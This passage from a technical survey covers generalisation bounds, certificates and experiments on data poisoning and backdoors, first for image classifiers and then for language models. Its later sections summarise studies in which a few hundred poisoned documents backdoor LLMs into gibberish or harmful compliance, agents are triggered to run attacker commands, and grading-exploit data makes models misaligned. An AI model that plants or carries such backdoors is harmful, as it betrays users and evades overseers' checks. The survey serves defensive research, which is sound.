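The inequality holds even if the attacker alters every image, and however the attacker chooses the noise. Tao and colleagues prove it for whole distributions and say that a bound on robust generalisation would be a useful addition. For clean error, ordinary uniform convergence is enough, because the original sample S still consists of independent draws from D:

err_D(f) ≤ rob_S′(f) at radius r + ε

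The ordinary VC dimension controls ε here, even though the training is robust. With the same million classifiers and a robust error of 2% on the altered images, the clean population error is at most 3.3%. If the attacker can also replace a fraction η of the examples completely, the bound increases by η.

In experiments by Tao and colleagues, adversarial training at 8 levels raised accuracy to between 83% and 87% for all six attacks and gave 85% on clean data.

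The guarantee holds only if the training radius is at least as large as the noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed noise to resist adversarial training. With noise of 8 levels on every image and a training radius of 4, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 48.2%. When they left 20% of the images clean, accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 79.4% for training on those clean images alone.

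According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), researchers had generally agreed that noise does little harm when the training radius is at least the size of the noise, but an attack called EntF challenges this view. EntF perturbs training images so that different classes share features. This is consistent with the bound, because if the classes become harder to separate, the robust training error can be high, and the bound then allows a high clean error too.

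### Doubling the radius

A combined attacker can change both the training inputs and the test inputs. If it changes each training input by at most r and each test input by at most s, then any point within s of a clean training input is within r + s of that input's poisoned copy. When r = s, low robust error at radius 2r on the poisoned data therefore implies low robust error at radius r on the clean training data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) state this result for any distribution and any attack within the radius in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*.

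It also covers triggers of size r, because adding a trigger is one of the allowed test changes. A triggered image gets the attacker's label ℓ only if ℓ is its true label or the classifier makes a robust mistake on it. If a share κ of images have label ℓ, then

trigger error ≥ 1 − κ − rob_D(f) at radius r

A defender needs this kind of lower bound. With κ = 10% and a population robust error of 5%, at most 15% of triggered images can get the attacker's label.

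To use this bound, the owner must achieve a low robust training error at radius 2r. No classifier can do so if two poisoned images with different labels are within 4r of each other. Since the attacker can move each image by r, clean images with different labels must be more than 6r apart to rule this out. For r = 8 levels, they must differ by more than 48 levels in at least one colour value. Most pairs of photographs differ by this much, but a network may still fail to fit the data robustly.

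Going from the training sample to the population also requires a margin for robust error, and the known margins for deep networks are vacuous. The required radius can also be large. The 16-level backdoor trigger of Yu and colleagues would require training at a radius of 32 levels, and a bright patch can change a colour value by its full range.

### Why the original radius isn't enough

Tao and colleagues' 2022 paper shows how an attack can make adversarial training at radius r fail. They call it a stability attack because it targets the trained model's robustness. In their simplified data model, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature has average y, and many weak features each have average ay, where a is small. All the features are noisy.

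The attacker moves every training feature by r towards the correct label, which raises the averages to (1 + r)y and (a + r)y. Adversarial training then moves each feature the learner uses by r in the opposite direction. The two changes cancel, so the learner solves the original problem and learns the best ordinary classifier. This classifier relies on the weak features, which an attacker can easily reverse at test time.

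For example, when there are 30,000 weak features with a = 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/3, and r = 0.02, the resulting classifier is almost perfect on clean inputs but only about 0.1% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature would be 99.8% accurate under the same attack. Tao and colleagues prove that the learner ignores the weak features only if it trains at a radius of at least r + a, which is 0.03 here. The general guarantee would require a radius of 0.04.

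Moving the features towards the wrong label instead harms ordinary training more. But in this model, adversarial training at radius r withstands it and learns to use only the strong feature.

Tao and colleagues also tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and noise of 8 levels. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, also at 8 levels.

| Training images | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
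|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 levels | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | 8 levels | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned | 14 levels | 80.0% | 48.6% |

The attack raised clean accuracy by six points, so an owner who checked only clean accuracy would have been reassured. Training at 14 levels, slightly less than 2r, restored robustness but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. The attack did little damage when most of the data were clean. With 80% clean images, robust accuracy under a weaker attack was 50.6%, the same as with no poisoning.

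### A stability bound that depends on the data

The stability bounds of Xing and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues don't change when an attacker poisons the data, because they hold for every training set. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) uses on-average stability instead. This is how much the loss on a fresh draw z falls when z replaces one training example, averaged over the training set, z and the algorithm's randomness. Like uniform stability, it bounds the expected generalisation gap, but it can be smaller for easy distributions.

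For a convex loss, a constant step size s and T steps within one pass, their bound on the robust gap is

2sLKrT + (2sLT/n)·(2.4g + 2√(2LKr)) + (4L/n)·√(sTE₀)

where L and K limit how fast the loss and its gradient change, as before. The new quantities are g, which measures how much the gradients of single examples vary around their average, and E₀, the amount by which the initial robust population loss exceeds the lowest possible. Poisoning can change both.

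The first term is the same as in Xiao and colleagues' bound and is by far the largest. With L = K = 1, s = 0.01, r = 8/255, g = 0.5, E₀ = 1 and one pass through 50,000 examples, the three terms are about 31, 0.03 and 0.002. Poisoning affects only the last two, so it can hardly change the total.

For non-convex losses, the bound also depends on the curvature of the loss at the starting weights and on the expected robust loss of the trained network, raised to a power below 1. In the one-pass theorem, the allowed step sizes keep this power below about 0.023 for 50,000 examples. Reducing the robust loss to a quarter of its value would then lower the bound by only about 3% if nothing else changed. In the multi-pass version, the power can reach one half, so the same reduction could halve the bound. At any positive radius, neither bound goes to zero as n grows if the number of passes is fixed.

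Wang and colleagues apply the bounds to the poisoned distribution, which consists of new examples altered in the same way as the training set. They sampled from it by poisoning the CIFAR-10 test set as well as the training set. The noise was at most 8 levels, and the training radius was 4. Three of the attacks they tested, including the stability attack of Tao and colleagues, narrowed the robust gap. On CIFAR-100, stronger versions of that attack reduced both the gap and the robust test accuracy.

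In the model with weak features, the gap is almost zero even though the classifier has a robust error of 99.9% on clean inputs. The attacker's noise and the test-time change cancel on new poisoned inputs, just as they do in training, so robust error is almost zero on both the poisoned training data and new poisoned data.

An owner who sets aside part of a poisoned data set for testing would see only the small gap. Running strong attacks on images known to be clean would reveal the problem.

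### Certificates that cover both stages

Certificates can also cover individual predictions against combined attacks. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) let the owner set four limits on the attacker: the number of changed training examples, how far each one moves, how much its label changes and how far the test input moves. The certificate guarantees that no attack within all four limits changes the prediction.

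Rose and Oprea use randomised smoothing, in which many models trained on randomly altered data vote on the prediction. Each model trains on a random subsample with noise added to its inputs and labels, and the test input also gets noise. If the attack barely changes the distribution of the random data, the vote shares can't change much either. Rose and Oprea show how to combine f-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are, for the separate stages.

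Here is a rough calculation with total variation distance, the simplest such measure. Suppose each model trains on 200 random draws from 50,000 images, and the attacker has changed 50 of the images in any way. About 18% of subsamples contain a changed image, so each label's vote share can move by at most about 18 percentage points. The attacker therefore cannot overturn a vote of 75% to 25%.

If the attacker also moves the test input by half the standard deviation of its Gaussian noise, the distribution of the noisy input changes by about 20%. The combined limit is then 18% + 82% × 20%, or about 34 points. A vote of 75% to 25% is no longer certified, but 90% to 10% is. Rose and Oprea can use sharper measures than this one. In practice, the owner estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models and must allow for sampling error.

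The method includes several earlier certificates as special cases. RAB (2023) adds Gaussian noise to the full training set, and BagFlip (2022) combines subsampling with random changes to features and labels. Rose and Oprea report the first certificates for subsampling with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise when the attacker can move each poisoned example only a limited distance.

Other certificates analyse training directly. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) covers support vector machines and neural networks, including graph neural networks. According to Rose and Oprea, this line of work relies on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks. *FullCert* (2024) provides deterministic certificates that cover training and inference together.

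The owner can turn these joint certificates into a population bound in the same way as certificates against poisoning alone, by counting the clean test images whose predictions are both correct and certified. If the training set may already be poisoned, the certificate must again cover twice as many training changes.

Smoothing is much less suitable when the attacker alters every training image. A change of 8 levels in every colour value has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, and over a subsample of 200 images the combined length is about 25. To keep the shift in the vote to 20 points, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 49 times the full colour range, which would destroy the images. Adversarial training at a larger radius is more practical, but its guarantee for the population depends on a non-vacuous robust generalisation bound.

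## Language models, generative models and other settings beyond classification

A language model's output usually has no single right answer, so a bound needs a measure of error other than the rate of wrong labels used for classifiers. In pretraining, the usual measure is the average loss per token. Once people use the model, the share of responses that show some unwanted behaviour often matters more. Tokens in the same document also aren't independent examples. The non-vacuous bounds for language models assume clean text, so most of the evidence about poisoned models comes from experiments.

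### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the pretraining text or a fixed number of documents to poison a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

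The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well despite this 22-fold drop in the poisoned share.

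Two further tests gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, for poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, the attacker poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

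These are simple behaviours in fairly small models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that getting a model to produce gibberish doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested did not survive post-training.

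### Why fractions don't explain the result

If no token can have a loss above 20 nats, 420,000 poisoned tokens out of 260 billion change the average training loss by at most 0.00003 nats. A bound on average loss therefore stays almost the same after the attack, but it doesn't limit the loss on prompts that contain the trigger, because the trigger almost never appears in ordinary text.

Bounds on the trigger error divide by the poisoning budget η, so they become loose when η is small. The backdoor bound of Wang, Kundu and colleagues stays below 100% only if the model's expected loss on the poisoned mixture is below 0.00016%, and no known bound for a language model guarantees a loss close to that low.

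Manoj and Blum's theorem is stated in terms of the number of poisoned examples, but that number is proportional to the VC dimension, which grows with the number of parameters. The theorem's number would rise roughly twentyfold between the smallest and largest of these models, while 250 documents were enough for both. The two results are compatible because the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* shows that a single example can be enough, but only for much simpler models.

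In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) looked for an explanation in a model they could solve exactly. The data form two Gaussian clouds, and the attacker shifts a share η of one cloud by a trigger and changes the labels. If a linear classifier can reach 97.7% accuracy on clean data and the attacker poisons 1% of one cloud, the trigger must be about 23 times as long as the standard deviation of the noise for the attack to succeed 90% of the time. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as much data, the trigger must be ten times longer. For a classifier that also learns one quadratic feature, the same reduction makes the required trigger only 3.2 times longer, because its length grows like the fourth root of 1/η instead of the square root.

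Learning features therefore makes rare poison more effective, and networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same advantage. But the theory still doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough as the data grow. If the data grow 22-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the trigger has to become about 2.2 times stronger. In the language-model experiments, the trigger phrase didn't change. Larger models may compensate by learning from fewer examples, but an analysis of a fixed-size model can't capture this effect.

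When a smooth loss is at its minimum, a small shift in the weights raises it only in proportion to the square of the shift. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the damage to performance on clean text is then generally proportional to η². In their pretraining runs, however, the damage followed a non-integer power of η that changed with model size and training time.

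In a regression model where rare, very large examples carry much of the signal, the damage from poisoning is proportional to the amount of poison raised to a power. For one choice of how rare these examples are, the power is 0.6 if the number of dimensions grows with the data and 1.33 if data are plentiful. Cutting the poison a hundredfold then reduces the damage by a factor of about 16 in the first case and 460 in the second, compared with 10,000 in the smooth case, where the power is 2. Applying this result to language models depends on a hypothesis about the curvature of their loss, and the theory doesn't cover trigger error.

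### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour, in which the backdoor makes an agent that operates a computer run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, poisoned only this stage, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent. The table shows the results when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts ran the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

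| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in the user's request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string planted in the agent's input | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on general benchmarks were within one point of an unpoisoned model's.

Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with much less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour and on later training. The training text was the same size in every run, so these runs can't separate the effect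 of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text.

Larger models are more vulnerable in the table, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the reverse for an attack that shifts a model's preferences through public discussions. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised the preference for the attacker's favoured option from 55.3% to 73.9%. About 40% of that shift remained after fine-tuning, compared with less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

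In another fine-tuning attack, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. This would be expected if the clean examples train the model to do the opposite on similar inputs. A trigger that never appears in clean data avoids that conflict.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

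Clean data can make a fixed amount of poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so the training data contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, 72% of the fine-tuned model's answers to prompts mentioning Michael were in German, and none of its other answers were.

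The extra training steps don't explain this, because training just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers. The backdoor went from useless to reliable when the poisoned share of the training data fell from 100% to 4.8%. In a small MNIST classifier, adding 9,000 clean digits to 500 poisoned ones similarly raised attack success on digits the attacker had never poisoned from 9.8% to 60.5%.

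Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always occurs together with the number task, so the model can attribute the German instruction to either. The penalty favours the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller weight. Ordinary conversation doesn't contain the task, so nothing happens there. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves the name. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model shows a share of the trait equal to

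1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The penalty acts like adding imaginary clean examples, a of the task and c of the name, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the share for 5,000 poisoned examples rises from 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples.

With unlimited clean data, the formula becomes n_p/(n_p + c), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Granziol's formula for kernel regression, k/(nλ + k), has the same form. The attacker needs a fixed share if λ stays fixed as the data set grows, but only a fixed number if nλ stays fixed. So even in these simple models, whether the count or the share matters depends on how regularisation strength changes with the amount of data.

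The formula fits the experiments only roughly. With q = 1, it gives the strongest effect when about half the data are poisoned, but in training sets of 30,000 lists the German rate peaked at 30% poison. It also can't explain why another model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones.

The type of clean data also matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. This may help explain why extra clean data had little effect in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning test. They varied the number of harmless instructions but always included equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, so the training data already contained that contrast.

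A defender therefore can't prove that a suspicious subset is harmless by training a model on it alone and finding no bad behaviour. Certificates avoid this problem if they cover the whole training set.

### Behaviour outside the training distribution

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on narrow data can change a model's behaviour broadly. Clarke and colleagues recount that Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues also introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from data in which the two never appear together.

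Clarke and colleagues turned the bird names into an ordinary backdoor by adding a user's name as the trigger. With 600 poisoned examples, 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to that user showed the old-fashioned persona. After they added 20,000 examples with current bird names and other users, this rose to 71.9%, according to an automated judge they found lenient.

As with triggered images, an ordinary generalisation bound can't rule this out. The distribution D contains only requests for bird names, so a request for a short story has probability zero under D, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't help.

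Memorisation capacity explains why a large model can behave differently on such inputs, but the particular behaviour depends heavily on what the model learned before fine-tuning. A PAC-Bayes bound could use the pretrained model as its prior, but it would still limit the error only on D.

The owner can define a new test distribution, such as general questions, have a fixed judge score the answers and apply Hoeffding's inequality as before. Choosing the questions is difficult. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data in which 20% of the examples exploited flaws in how a task was graded, always under a special system prompt. Under that prompt, 15.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.5% under a normal prompt and 9.5% under a different prompt that resembled the special one. An owner who tested the model only under the normal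 prompt would have seen almost no change from the original model.

### Generated training images

Owners with few images sometimes enlarge their training set with a generative model that produces variations of each one. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* considers an attacker who hides triggers in some of the generated images. Its clean-error theorem extends the bound of Yu and colleagues:

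err_D(f) ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · (ξ + 2ζ) + complexity term + sampling term

Here ξ is the error, on the poisoned training set, of a surrogate network that the attacker trains in place of the victim's. ζ bounds how far the victim's outputs can differ from the surrogate's on any input. The experiments use α = 20%, which makes the first factor 4.5. If ξ is 1% and ζ is 0.01, the first term is 13.5%.

The theorem assumes that some choice of the victim's weights matches the surrogate this closely. If both networks have the same architecture, ζ can be zero. The victim's training must also find weights that fit the data at least as well as the matching ones. The owner doesn't need to assume this, because they can measure the network's training error directly.

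The independence assumption is a more serious problem. Yu and colleagues' proof treats the untouched images as independent draws from D, but four variations of one photograph aren't independent, and they come from the generator instead of D. The new proof reuses the old bound without addressing this.

This attack makes the problem easy to avoid because it doesn't change the original images. They are still independent draws, so uniform convergence on them bounds the clean error, whatever the generated images contain. With 1,000 originals and a million classifiers, the margin is 9.4 points. Generated images may improve the network, but they don't reduce this margin.

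The guarantee for the trigger error is weaker. It keeps the term from Yu and colleagues' adversarial condition, which is the clean network's average confidence in the target label on triggered images of that label. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this confidence was 0.33 for existing attacks on original images, 0.45 for existing attacks on generated images and 0.38 for the new attack. With the constants from Yu and colleagues' appendix, the new attack's 0.38 alone adds 76 percentage points to the bound. A lower confidence doesn't always mean a more successful attack, since the new attack succeeded 72% of the time and the best earlier attack on original images succeeded 41% of the time.

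### Preferences and rewards

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, and its error is how far its expected reward falls below the best policy's.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) gives provable guarantees for learning from a fixed set of comparisons when an attacker has corrupted a fraction of them. The attacker may reverse preferences or alter the recorded behaviour. The method builds on existing algorithms that tolerate corrupted numerical rewards. How it uses them depends on the data's coverage, meaning how well the data represent the situations and actions that matter for a good policy.

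By the nasty-noise argument, the poisoning budget alone can't limit the damage, which also depends on how well the comparisons cover the requests seen after deployment. With a budget of 1%, an attacker can hide which response is better for a type of request that makes up 2% of the comparisons. If that type makes up 40% of requests after deployment, a learner that guesses wrong gives the worse response 40% of the time.

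The count-based results may not carry over to this setting. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests.

### Contrastive and in-context learning

Contrastive learning trains a model to match each image with its own caption rather than the other captions in the batch. The loss for a clean pair therefore depends on every other pair in the batch, including poisoned ones. The additive bound assumes that each poisoned example affects only its own term in the average, which is false here. If η is 1% and batches contain 100 random pairs, about 63% of batches contain at least one poisoned pair. In the worst case, the additive term grows from 1 percentage point to about 63, even if the loss can't exceed 1.

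Filtering the data first might help, but knowing the poisoned share η isn't enough to do it well. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned multimodal data and gives experimental results but no generalisation bound. In one test with half the data poisoned, the filter removed half the data and caught 92% of the poison. A simpler filter that was given the true value of η also removed half the data but caught only 51% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would.

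During in-context learning, a language model receives a few solved examples in its prompt and applies the pattern to a new input without changing its weights. The prompt might contain only 24 examples, so one poisoned example is about 4% of the data, and bounds that need large samples are of little use.

Partition-and-vote certificates still work, because they don't depend on how the learner uses its examples. The owner can split the 24 examples into eight fixed blocks of three, run the model on each block separately with fixed random choices, and take a majority vote. If all eight answers agree, changing any three examples can't overturn the result. The drawback is that each answer relies on only three examples. The certificate covers only the examples in the prompt, not poisoning during pretraining, which would give all eight runs the same backdoor.
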